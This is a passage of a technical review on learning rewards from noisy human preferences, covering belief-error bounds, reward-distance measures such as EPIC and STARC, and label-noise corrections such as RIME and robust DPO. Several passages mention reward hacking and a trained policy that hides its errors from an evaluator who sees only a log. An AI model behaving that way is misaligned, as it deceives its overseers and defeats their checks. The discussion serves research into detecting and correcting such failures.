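The coefficient $\kappa_P$ measures how much the environment forgets. Take any two hidden states and the same action, and compare the probabilities of what comes next:

$$\kappa_P = \min_{s,\,s',\,a} \sum_x \min\{P(x \mid s, a),\, P(x \mid s', a)\}.$$

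When $\kappa_P = 1$, the next state doesn't depend on the current one, and when $\kappa_P = 0$, there are two states that never lead to the same next state. The coefficient $\kappa_\Phi$ measures the same overlap for observations. When $\kappa_\Phi = 1$, observations carry no information about the hidden state, and when $\kappa_\Phi = 0$, there are two states that never produce the same observation.

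With $\kappa_\Phi = 0.5$, the condition holds only if $\kappa_P$ is above 0.6. If $\kappa_P$ is above 0.75, the condition holds for any observations. When it holds, the expected belief error is at most $1/(1-\alpha)$ times a one-step error proportional to the model's error. The factor $1/(1-\alpha)$ is 2 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and about 8 in the paper's four-state example, where $\alpha = 0.88$.

The condition is easier to satisfy when observations are uninformative, because they barely move the belief and a wrong observation model therefore does little harm. It also excludes many of the hidden facts in earlier sections. For example, an evaluator's expertise doesn't change during a conversation, so $\kappa_P = 0$ and $\alpha$ can't fall below 1. Yet a long history is most informative about facts that persist. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition can be conservative when hidden states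 change slowly. It is sufficient but not necessary, so filtering may still work well when the condition fails.

### The part of the error that comparisons do not reduce

The main theorem bounds the error in the reward weights by the sum of a sampling error, a model-mismatch error and a regularisation bias. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

$$\underbrace{\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\rho\sqrt{N}}}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{\frac{T F\,\epsilon_b}{\sqrt{\zeta}}}_{\text{model mismatch}} + \underbrace{W\sqrt{\zeta}}_{\text{regularisation}}.$$

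There are $N$ comparisons, $d$ features and $T$ steps in each trajectory. $F$ and $W$ bound the size of the features and the weights, and $\epsilon_b$ bounds the average belief error along a trajectory. The constant $\zeta$ keeps the error measure usable when some features hardly vary in the data, but it adds its own bias. $\rho$ reflects how flat the logistic curve can get when one trajectory is much better than the other.

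More comparisons shrink only the sampling error. With the paper's choice of $\zeta$, the other two terms shrink roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\epsilon_b}$, so cutting them tenfold requires beliefs that are a hundred times more accurate. Once $N$ is on the order of $1/\epsilon_b$, the sampling error is no larger than the other two terms, and a better model of the environment may help more than extra labels.

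Zolnouri and Cayci tested each stage separately on synthetic problems. In the filtering test, the belief error rose and then levelled off over 25 steps, and it was roughly proportional to the error in the model. To test the estimation of dynamics, they used five problems screened for favourable conditions, with 80,000 recordings per run, and started the learner near the right answer. After 20 rounds, the median error had fallen to 42% of its starting value. With a close approximation to unlimited data, it fell to 29%.

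The reward-learning test skipped both of those stages and added errors of a chosen size directly to the beliefs. It used 20 hidden states, five features, ten-step trajectories and between 10 and 50,000 comparisons, with 100 trials per setting. The median error in the weights fell as the number of comparisons increased. For a given number of comparisons, larger belief errors generally led to larger errors in the weights. The labels followed the Bradley-Terry model under the correct beliefs, so the test didn't cover cases where the model of the evaluator's mistakes is wrong.

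The errors stayed below the theoretical bound, but the bound is too loose to predict their size. With these settings and the smallest belief error tested, 0.05, the bound stays near 8 even with unlimited comparisons, whereas the limits on the weights and features already keep the error below 4. The bound also loosens exponentially as trajectories get longer. The factor $1/\rho$ is about 9.5 for the ten-step trajectories and would be nearly 500 million for hundred-step ones.

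The theorem's measure of error also gives little weight to features that barely vary in the comparisons. If the recordings contain only slow movements, a learner could score well on this measure and still misjudge the value of joint speed, the mistake that made the Reacher arm spin.

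## How can one tell that a reward has been misidentified?

Held-out comparisons usually come from the same recordings as the training data, so they may not reveal even a severe error if the misjudged behaviour is rare there. Suppose a robot does something strange in 1% of its recorded trajectories, and the reward model badly overrates it. A policy trained on that reward could do the strange thing on every attempt. But only about 2% of comparisons involve such a trajectory, so getting all of them wrong would lower accuracy by at most two percentage points. A small test set may not contain the behaviour at all. In 2022, Tien and colleagues used test comparisons among 60 trajectories, and a random sample of that size would include no examples of a behaviour this rare 55% of the time.

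The loss that matters is regret, the amount by which a policy's average true return falls short of the best policy's. A learned reward with low test error can still lead to a policy with high regret, unless something limits how often the policy does things that are rare in the test set.

### Comparing the trained policy with a good one

The test from the first section trains a policy on the learned reward, then uses that reward to score both this policy and a known good one. Tien and colleagues also ran it on Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and with smaller datasets. Across Reacher, Feeding, Itch Scratching and Lunar Lander, with 780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons each, the trained policy, though worse at the task, got the higher learned return in all 12 cases. The learned reward's accuracy in predicting preferences would have been a poor guide, since on Reacher it rose from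 93.9% with the smallest dataset to 96.6% with the largest, while the policy's true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

The good policy in these experiments came from training on the true reward, but expert demonstrations could replace that policy. The test also requires someone to train the new policy, which can be expensive or dangerous, and to recognise that it behaves badly. An evaluator who sees only the software assistant's log would approve of the policy that hides its errors and have no reason to suspect the reward.

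A good policy doesn't prove that the reward is right. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers outcome $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$, and a learner that infers the ranking $A$, $C$, $B$. The agent correctly goes to $A$. If $A$ later becomes unreachable, it goes to $C$, the user's least preferred outcome.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

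Gleave and colleagues proposed comparing the reward functions directly. Their measure is EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), the distance that Tien and colleagues used in the experiments on noise and hidden food. It works as follows:

1. Choose a coverage distribution, which is a collection of transitions from a state $s$ by an action $a$ to a next state $s'$.
2. Remove any potential shaping from each reward by computing
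$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$
where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and an action drawn independently at random.
3. Find the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over the coverage distribution. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

Distances run from 0, for rewards that agree up to scale and shaping, to 1, for opposite ones.

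A simple example shows what step 2 does. A spoon is either empty or full, and there is no discounting. The true reward gives 2 points for emptying a full spoon into the patient's mouth. A shaped version moves one of those points to when the spoon fills.

| Transition | True reward | Shaped reward | Either one after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty → empty | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Empty → full | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
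| Full → empty | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Full → full | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

If all four transitions are equally common, the original columns have a correlation of 0.58, which would give a distance of 0.46. After step 2 the columns are identical, so the distance is 0.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret. If $R$ is the true reward, then

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}.$$

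Here $\|R\|_2$ measures the typical size of the true reward. The constant $K$ must be large enough that, at every time step, neither reward's best policy makes any transition more than $K$ times as often as it appears in the coverage distribution. If at some step one of these policies is certain to make a transition that has probability 1/1,000 in the coverage distribution, $K$ is at least 1,000. If the coverage distribution omits that transition, the theorem gives no bound. The bound is also loose. When the true reward is always +1 or −1, no policy's return can fall more than $2/(1-\gamma)$ below the best, so the bound improves on this limit only when $K \times D_{\text{EPIC}}$ is below 1/8.

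To show what poor coverage can hide, Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage for a task in which a ball has to get round a wall to a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it pays more than the goal does. They compared it with a reward learned from preferences, using transitions from random actions, from an expert and from a mixture of the two:

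| Reward | Distance, random actions | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

A policy trained on the true reward scored −5.2. Mirage looked like the better reward when tested on random or expert behaviour alone, because neither included enough visits near the remote spot. Only a mixture of the two ranked the rewards correctly.

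The distances that Tien and colleagues measured are easier to read as correlations:

| Reward model | Distance on recordings ($\rho$) | Distance on policy behaviour ($\rho$) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 0.165 (0.95) | 0.130 (0.97) |
| Noisy labels | 0.136 (0.96) | 0.164 (0.95) |
| Food in the input | 0.165 (0.95) | 0.309 (0.81) |
| Food hidden | 0.684 (0.06) | 0.699 (0.02) |
| Smaller network | 0.233 (0.89) | 0.598 (0.28) |
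| Larger network | 0.210 (0.91) | 0.707 (0.00) |

On the recordings, only the missing food shows up as a problem. Even on policy behaviour, the correlation drops only from 0.97 with clean labels to 0.95 with noisy ones, although the noisy labels led to much worse policies.

The first and third rows both describe a reward model with clean labels and full inputs. They match on the recordings but not on policy behaviour, and Tien and colleagues don't explain why. The two comparisons may have used behaviour from different policies, which would change the coverage distribution.

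All of this requires the true reward, which is seldom available outside a benchmark. Gleave and colleagues suggest using a trusted substitute. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the substitute is within 0.05 of the truth and a learned reward is within 0.10 of the substitute, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the truth, but someone still has to establish the 0.05 bound. If there is no trusted substitute, they suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and trusting the largest group that agree. This could catch a fault in one method, but methods trained on labels from the same misinformed evaluator may all learn the same wrong reward.

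### Later distance measures

Step 2 of EPIC draws states independently, so it evaluates the reward model on impossible transitions, such as a household robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward can give almost any value for these transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) replaced the random next states with ones predicted by a model of the environment. The resulting measure, DARD, predicted policy performance better than EPIC in two simulated settings, one with several moving agents and one with a robot arm. DARD needs a reasonably accurate transition model and has no regret bound.

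Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that EPIC's bound depends on the size of the reward, when it should depend on the difference in return between the best and worst policies. Their STARC measures remove shaping, along with differences in how a reward is spread across an action's possible outcomes when the expected reward is the same. For example, if an action succeeds half the time, giving 10 points for success and none for failure ranks policies the same way as giving 5 in either case. STARC then rescales the rewards and measures the distance between them. This distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically. Up to constant factors, it bounds the worst-case regret from above and below, so that regret is low if and only if the distance is small. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions.

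In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC. Estimates were less reliable in Reacher, where states are continuous. A shaped copy of the true reward should have had a distance of 0 from it, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated reward. These distances ranked the three rewards correctly, but 0.90 was too far from 0 to indicate that the shaped copy was equivalent to the true reward.

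### Signs that don't require the true reward

Distribution shift is measurable without knowing the true reward. For each learned reward, Tien and colleagues took 50 trajectories from the training recordings and 50 from the resulting policy. They trained a classifier to tell which set each state and action came from. The classifier's log-odds $\ell$ estimate how much more likely a state and action are under the policy's distribution $q$ than under the recordings' distribution $p$, and

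$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_p[\ell] = D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) + D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q).$$

Hiding the food from the reward model raised this estimate from 4.7 to 45.7. If the two terms are equal, the first figure corresponds to typical odds of about 10 to 1 and the second to odds of billions to 1. Fifty trajectories are too few to establish odds that high, so the larger figure mainly means that the classifier could easily tell the two sets apart.

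Smaller changes in the estimate are hard to interpret. Noisy labels usually raised it but lowered it slightly in one setting. Removing distractors lowered it from 18.7 to 8.6 in Itch Scratching but raised it from 4.7 to 7.0 in Feeding. A policy that improves on the recordings will also differ from them, so a large shift is a reason to inspect the new behaviour, not proof that it is bad. Nor does a small shift prove that the policy is safe, since the robot that opened the wrong drawer was repeating a mistake it already made often.

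Researchers can look for the cause inside the reward model with gradient saliency, which measures how much the learned reward would change if each input rose slightly, $\partial \hat r/\partial(s,a)$, at every step of a trajectory. In Reacher, the saliency map showed a reward for moving away from the target along one axis and a reward, instead of a penalty, for effort at one of the two joints. Tien and colleagues also plotted the range of each input, because the weight on joint speed was small but had a large effect at the speeds the arm reached.

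The choice of trajectory matters here too. In Feeding, the gradient for the spoon's position is wrong only after the spoon passes the mouth, when it should change sign but doesn't. Tien and colleagues could see this because they used trajectories from the trained policy. Reading the map also requires knowing what each input means and which way its gradient should point, which is feasible for a list of joint angles but much harder for pixels or text.

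### Signs in the labels

Some problems can be detected before anyone fits a reward. As an earlier section explained, pooled labels can't distinguish a like-minded group with a 10% flip rate from an error-free group in which 10% of people have the opposite preference. Asking each person to label the same pair twice reveals the difference. In both groups, labels from two random people agree 82% of the time. Two labels from the same person also agree 82% of the time in the like-minded group, but they always agree in the error-free group.

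Let $a_{\text{same}}$ be the agreement rate for two labels from the same person, and $a_{\text{random}}$ the rate for labels from two random people. If repeated labels are independent apart from the person's settled preference, the share of the variance in labels explained by who is judging is

$$\frac{a_{\text{same}} - a_{\text{random}}}{1 - a_{\text{random}}}.$$

This share is 0 for the like-minded group and 1 for the divided one. It reflects lasting differences between annotators, such as expertise or income, even if nobody recorded them. Where the dataset does record a context, such as the instructions each annotator received, the same calculation works with labels from people who had the same context. The share will look too high if annotators remember their first answer.

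Reward gaps that don't add up are another sign, but detecting them takes a lot of data. In the earlier example with a 10% flip rate, the estimated gaps for the two steps added up to 2.83, while the direct estimate was 2.05. Sampling error would hide this difference unless each of the three pairs had about 150 labels, whereas MultiPref has four per pair.

A cycle of majority preferences, like the one in the previous section, is stronger evidence. Given enough labels, uniform flips can't produce a cycle because they leave every majority intact, but pooling groups with different preferences can. If three groups of equal size rank the options $A,B,C$; $B,C,A$; and $C,A,B$, then two thirds of people prefer $A$ to $B$, two thirds prefer $B$ to $C$, and two thirds prefer $C$ to $A$.

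Pairs with an obvious answer help identify the kind of noise, because random flips still affect them but Bradley-Terry mistakes almost never do. A related check is whether the reward model is calibrated, meaning that the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measured this for reward models on RewardBench 2 by turning their scores for four responses into a probability that each was best. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate, though not always. The benchmark's answers are mostly verified, so these results don't show how well the models fit the choices of ordinary evaluators.

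None of these checks would expose a consistently misinformed evaluator, such as the one who sees only the software assistant's log.

### Do benchmarks predict the trained policy?

Developers of language models rarely have anything like a true reward, so they often choose reward models by benchmark score. Early studies gave this practice little support. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between reward model accuracy and policy performance. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with policy performance.

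A reward model's score on *RewardBench 2* is a good predictor of how well it picks the best of several answers. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers from the same language model, their scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks. The score was much less informative about policy training, as an earlier section described. Training with any reward model that scored above a modest level, and whose base model and training prompts suited the policy, raised the policy's average on nine tasks from 54.1 to around 60.

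Distribution shift probably explains part of the contrast. Picking the best of 16 answers can make any answer at most 16 times as likely as before, so the analogue of the constant $K$ in Gleave and colleagues' bound is at most 16 here, while policy training has no such limit.

Accuracy also counts all errors equally, although some do no harm. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed a simple policy that adjusts one number, a logit, for each possible answer. Training raises an answer's logit at a rate of

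$$\pi(y)\,\big[\hat r(y) - \bar r\big],$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. Suppose a mediocre answer has a probability of 10% and a reward of 0.8, the best answer has a probability of 0.1% and a reward of 1, and everything else has a reward of −1. The mediocre answer's logit then rises about 89 times as fast, and the policy can get stuck there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 would lose accuracy but reach the best answer sooner.

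They also prove that errors on sufficiently improbable answers barely affect training. The theorem covers a fixed amount of training, and the probability below which it applies shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. It therefore doesn't contradict the Reacher result, in which the arm learned to spin at speeds absent from the recordings.

Shang and colleagues defined a version of accuracy that does not penalize a wrong ranking when all the worse answers score below the policy's average. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model to simulate the true reward. The new measure usually predicted how much the language models improved better than ordinary accuracy did, but every correlation was below 0.4 and some were negative.

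Lai and colleagues scored reward models by counting a verdict as correct only if the reasons behind it were also right. They report that this score had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with policy performance, against 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy. But the low correlations for accuracy depend heavily on RRM-32B, the reward model whose policy collapsed, which accuracy did not predict. Accuracy ranked the other six reward models fairly well. Recalculating from the published results for those six on the HelpSteer3 benchmark gives a correlation of 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter score.

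## Which corrections for noisy labels work, and what do they assume?

A learner can try to correct label errors by changing its loss or by finding and repairing labels that look wrong. At best, either approach recovers what clean labels would have provided. Even clean labels may not be enough, because in Tien and colleagues' experiments the Reacher arm learned to spin even though every label was correct.

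### Correcting the loss

Suppose every label has the same known probability $\varepsilon$ of being reversed. Let $\ell_{\text{given}}$ be the training loss on the recorded label and $\ell_{\text{reversed}}$ the loss on the opposite label. The corrected loss is

$$\tilde\ell = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_{\text{given}} - \varepsilon\,\ell_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Chowdhury and colleagues developed this approach for direct preference optimisation (DPO) in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024). The correction works on average. Write $\ell_+$ for the loss on the label the evaluator intended and $\ell_-$ for the loss on its opposite. The record shows the intended label with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the opposite one with probability $\varepsilon$, so

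$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde\ell] = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell_+ - \varepsilon\,\ell_-\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell_- - \varepsilon\,\ell_+\big]}{1-2\varepsilon} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell_+ = \ell_+.$$

The $\ell_-$ terms cancel, and the remaining fraction equals 1. With unlimited labels, the learner therefore finds the same reward as it would from clean labels. In the earlier example with 10% of labels flipped, it recovers the true gap of 2 instead of 1.42.

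The correction increases variance. At a flip rate of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the recorded label gets a weight of 1.125 and its opposite gets −0.125. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the weights are 3 and −2, so each label has a large effect on the loss and most of these effects cancel. Estimating a gap of 2 points as precisely as with clean labels takes about 2.3 times as many comparisons at a 10% flip rate and 58 times as many at 40%. At 50%, the denominator is zero and no correction exists.

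The negative weight also causes a subtler problem. For the Bradley-Terry loss, with $z$ as the predicted gap in favour of the recorded winner, the formula simplifies to

$$\tilde\ell = -\ln\sigma(z) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,z.$$

The ordinary loss levels off at zero once the prediction is confident, but the corrected loss keeps falling as $z$ grows. A flexible network with one label per pair can lower it indefinitely by exaggerating every gap, including those with the wrong sign. In practice, something else has to limit the gaps, such as early stopping or a penalty on large rewards.

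In 2024, Chowdhury and colleagues tested their loss on generating film reviews and on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The loss was more robust to noisy labels than ordinary DPO and several heuristic fixes.

### Estimating the flip rate

The correction needs a value for $\varepsilon$, and preference data rarely pin one down. If $A$ wins 80.5% of its comparisons with $B$, the gap could be 2 points with 10% of labels reversed, or 1.42 points with none reversed. A less reliable evaluator, with a lower $\beta$, can produce almost the same pattern as flips do:

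| True gap | A wins: β = 1, 10% flips | A wins: β = 0.75, no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.5% | 67.9% |
| 2 | 80.5% | 81.8% |
| 4 | 88.6% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 90.0% | 99.9% |

The two explanations make different predictions only when one option is much better than the other. Pairs with an obvious answer therefore help to identify the kind of noise, and can also be used to estimate how much there is. If 10 out of 100 labels on such pairs are wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. This assumes that evaluators slip as often on easy pairs as on hard ones.

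Repeated labels can also help, but only across several linked pairs. Comparing one pair many times still gives only one frequency. Three linked pairs give three frequencies, from which the learner can work out two reward gaps and a flip rate. Suppose $A$ beats $B$ 80.5% of the time, $B$ beats $C$ 80.5% of the time, and $A$ beats $C$ 88.6% of the time. The gaps from $A$ to $B$ and from $B$ to $C$ should sum to the gap from $A$ to $C$. Correcting for 5% flips gives two gaps of 1.65, which sum to 3.30, but a direct gap of 2.56. Correcting for 10% gives two gaps of 2 and a direct gap of 4, which is consistent. This method takes hundreds of labels per pair, which real datasets seldom have.

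Held-out accuracy puts an upper bound on the rate of random label flips. Even a perfect reward model can't predict which labels were flipped, so if a model matches 70% of the recorded labels, the flip rate can't be much above 30%.

Guessing too high does more damage than guessing too low. If the true flip rate is 10%, unlimited labels lead to these estimates:

| True gap | No correction | Assumes 5% | Assumes 10% | Assumes 15% |
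|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 2.56 | 4.00 | no finite value |

Automated estimates of the noise rate vary too much to settle what it is. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a program that looks for suspicious labels, on five public datasets. It flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback and 39.0% in HH-RLHF. For HH-RLHF, Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite earlier estimates of more than 25%. The corrected loss would use weights of 1.5 and −0.5 at a noise rate of 25%, but 2.8 and −1.8 at 39%. The 39.0% figure may also be too high, because Pan and colleagues score responses one at a time, whereas HH-RLHF records which of two responses someone preferred. A good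 response that lost to a better one could therefore look like a labeling error.

### Filtering and relabelling

Another approach looks for individual wrong labels, which avoids the need for a flip rate. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a label that contradicts a partly trained reward model is more likely to be wrong. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, built a method for robot tasks on this idea:

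1. Before any labels arrive, the agent explores, with a bonus for reaching states unlike those it has visited. The reward model learns to predict this bonus, which gives it a warm start in place of random values.
2. The evaluator labels some pairs of clips. For each pair, the reward model predicts the probability of the recorded label, and the negative logarithm of that probability measures how strongly the label contradicts the prediction.
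3. RIME keeps labels whose contradiction is below a lower threshold.
4. It reverses labels whose contradiction exceeds 6.9, which means that the reward model gave them a probability below 1 in 1,000.
5. It leaves out the labels in between, trains the reward model on the rest, and repeats from step 2 as training continues.

The lower threshold assumes that the loss on every correct label stays below some bound. If that bound is 0.1, the reward model gives each correct label a probability of at least 90%, so a reversed label has a probability below 10% and a loss of at least 2.35. RIME adds a margin to this threshold, wide at first and narrower later, because new behaviour from the policy can raise the loss on correct labels.

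Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with PEBBLE, the method it builds on, which has no defence against noise. A simulated evaluator reversed labels at random at five rates, up to 30%. Averaged over those rates and ten runs each, the trained policies scored as follows:

| Task | Measure | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Return | 692 | 838 |
| HalfCheetah | Return | 605 | 602 |
| Quadruped | Return | 209 | 416 |
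| Button Press | Success | 50.1% | 85.7% |
| Sweep Into | Success | 19.1% | 52.0% |
| Hammer | Success | 26.2% | 42.3% |

RIME's components work better together than alone. On Walker with 30% of labels flipped, PEBBLE's return was 431. Adding only the warm start raised it to 483, and filtering and reversing labels without a warm start raised it to 457, but the full method reached 741. Label smoothing, a common remedy in other fields, did not improve the return (425). It gives the reversed label a small positive weight, whereas the corrected loss gives it a negative weight, so smoothing shrinks the estimated gaps further.

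RIME still needs more labels as noise increases. With 500 labels on Walker, its return fell from 909 with 10% of labels flipped to 493 with 30% flipped. The return of 741 took 1,000 labels.

Its assumption about correct labels is also strong. On a close call, even an ideal reward model predicts about 50% and has a loss of about 0.69 whichever label it receives. Wrong choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model also help to show how large the difference in reward is between two responses, and a filter that drops or reverses those choices loses that information.

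Cheng and colleagues also tried RIME with five students who knew nothing about robotics. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 of their labels, and RIME clearly outperformed PEBBLE. Nearly 40% of the labels contradicted a reward function that experts had written for the task. If those had been random flips, the 100 labels would have contained about as much information as a handful of clean ones. More likely, the students made most of their errors on pairs that mattered little, or they valued different things than the experts did.

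### Errors that depend on what is compared

If people's mistakes cluster on certain pairs, a test with random flips could be misleading. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the constant flip rate with a probability $N(\tau_1, \tau_2)$ that depends on the two trajectories. They defined several kinds of feature-dependent noise:

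- Similarity noise affects pairs of trajectories that are close together. One version measures the distance between the raw states and actions, and another the distance between compressed representations of them.
- Magnitude noise depends on how much the trajectories differ in the size of some feature, such as the torque at the joints.
- Uncertainty noise reverses the labels on pairs for which the current reward model predicts the most similar returns.
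- Adversarial noise reverses the labels whose wrong version looks most plausible to the reward model, so as to get past RIME's filter.
- Hybrid noise combines uncertainty with similarity or magnitude.

They then trained RIME with the same share of wrong labels in different places. These are its average returns over five runs:

| Noise | HalfCheetah, 30% | HalfCheetah, 40% | Walker, 30% | Walker, 40% |
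|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 473 | 309 | 363 | 120 |
| Uncertainty | 182 | 2 | 498 | 113 |
| Adversarial | 408 | 26 | 550 | 217 |
| Similarity (raw distance) | 381 | 270 | 517 | 360 |
| Similarity–uncertainty hybrid (raw distance) | 295 | 0 | 369 | 170 |
| Magnitude | 440 | 114 | 625 | 271 |

The HalfCheetah results make sense given how RIME's filter works. When the reward model gives each option in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, neither label contradicts the prediction, so RIME keeps the wrong labels. Uncertainty noise also reverses every label on the pairs it selects, so those pairs have no correct majority to recover.

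On Walker, the pattern often reversed, and even the noise designed to defeat RIME did less damage than random flips. Some of these differences could be due to chance. On Walker at 30%, the returns of 498 and 363 had standard deviations of 130 and 177 across only five runs. The HalfCheetah difference at the same error rate, 182 against 473, is much larger than the spread across runs. Across the three walking and running tasks, feature-dependent noise led to a lower return than uniform noise in 83% of comparisons at a 10% error rate and 75% at 30%, but in only 46% at 20%.

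Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that don't try to remove noise, including PEBBLE. RIME was the best of the four in 6% of cases on HalfCheetah, 37% on Walker and 44% on Quadruped. Four equally good methods would each come first 25% of the time, so RIME beat that rate on Walker and Quadruped, but its filter was seldom worth using on HalfCheetah.

A corrected loss would also have trouble with such errors. Suppose evaluators reverse 20% of labels on pairs 1 point apart and none on pairs 4 points apart, for an average of 10%. Correcting every label for a 10% flip rate gives an estimate of 0.72 points for the narrow gap, which is still too low. It gives no finite estimate for the wide gap, which the ordinary loss would have estimated correctly.

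Errors between near-identical trajectories can be mild, because reversing a tiny difference misleads the learner only slightly. Li and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a model that reads images and text, label pairs of pictures from CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart. It was wrong 45.8% of the time, mostly on pictures that looked alike. The policy trained on its labels got a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was flipped at random (returns closer to zero are better). But a larger version with 7.0% errors led to −158, while random flips at that rate led to −22, so the models' errors were not always milder than random ones. The larger versions had only one run each.

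The similarity of two behaviours is also a poor guide to how much harm a wrong label does in tasks where a small difference decides the outcome. On Hammer, with 10% of labels wrong, the return was 1,378 under similarity noise and 4,058 under uniform noise. A slightly different grip may decide whether the robot drives in the nail. In a simulated football task, the image-reading labeller sometimes failed to detect that the ball was already in the goal, and none of the model sizes tested produced a successful policy.

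### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Before adding a correction, it makes sense to ask how much noise ordinary training can tolerate. Im and Li studied this for DPO and related losses. They assume that the language model's internal representations of the examples form two clusters, one for each preferred answer. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the share of new pairs that the trained model ranks wrongly stays close to zero as long as

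$$\varepsilon \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N}}\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples and $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are. With looser clusters, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is 16 times larger at a 40% flip rate than at 10%.

In experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, as predicted, accuracy withstood a higher flip rate on a dataset whose clusters were 18.3 units apart than on one whose clusters were 5.1 apart. Im and Li tested errors that follow the Bradley-Terry model as well as random flips, but they measured only ranking accuracy, not what the model wrote. They also expect the theorem to hold if each label has its own flip rate, with $\varepsilon$ as the average. This is plausible if the rates don't depend on the content of the pairs, but on HalfCheetah they did, and the average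 was a poor predictor of the outcome.

Pan and colleagues look for wrong labels by comparing each response with similar ones. Their method, SelectiveRM, matches recorded labels with the reward model's predictions using optimal transport, a technique for pairing two sets of items with the least total mismatch. The mismatch is greater if the responses differ in meaning or if the label contradicts the prediction. SelectiveRM leaves a fraction of the labels unmatched, equal to the estimated noise rate, and trains on the others. A label that contradicts the predictions for similar responses has a high mismatch, so it tends to be left out.

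This method assumes that similar responses deserve similar scores and that wrong labels stand out from their neighbours. If evaluators make the same mistake about a whole group of similar responses, the wrong labels match their neighbours and don't stand out. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They designed the method for noise that varies between responses but tested it on flips at fixed rates. With 20% flips, it explained 77% of the variance in the clean labels of PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, compared with 64% for ordinary training and 67% for a method that estimates the flip rates and adjusts the loss.

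A Qwen2.5-7B policy trained with SelectiveRM gave safe responses to 74.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, compared with 72.7% for one trained with the ordinary reward model. The gain was larger on a test of toxic content, from 21.7% to 26.8%. The judge counted any refusal as safe, so a policy that refused everything would have scored 100%, and these tests don't show whether the policies remained useful.

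Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, restrict the reward itself. Their model describes each response by a list of non-negative factors $\theta$ and computes the reward as

$$r = \theta^\top \Phi,$$

where $\Phi$ contains one non-negative weight per factor, shared by all responses. The training objective favours solutions in which few factors are active and most weights are near zero. The method needs no flip rate, but it assumes that a few factors explain real preferences, while errors and superficial cues mostly don't fit this structure.

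With 40% label noise, this reward model was up to 16.7% more accurate than an ordinary one, and about as accurate as an ordinary one trained with 10 to 20% noise. It also relied less on length. On a set of pairs where the worse answer is longer and better formatted, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

Duan and colleagues measured the effect of noise only on reward accuracy. For the policy test, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using a reward learned from a higher-quality dataset with no added noise. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers in 50% of comparisons and the original model's in 22%, and two human experts who judged 50 pairs also tended to prefer the trained model's answers. Because these comparisons were with the original model, they show that the training helped, but not that it helped more than training with an ordinary reward model would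 have.

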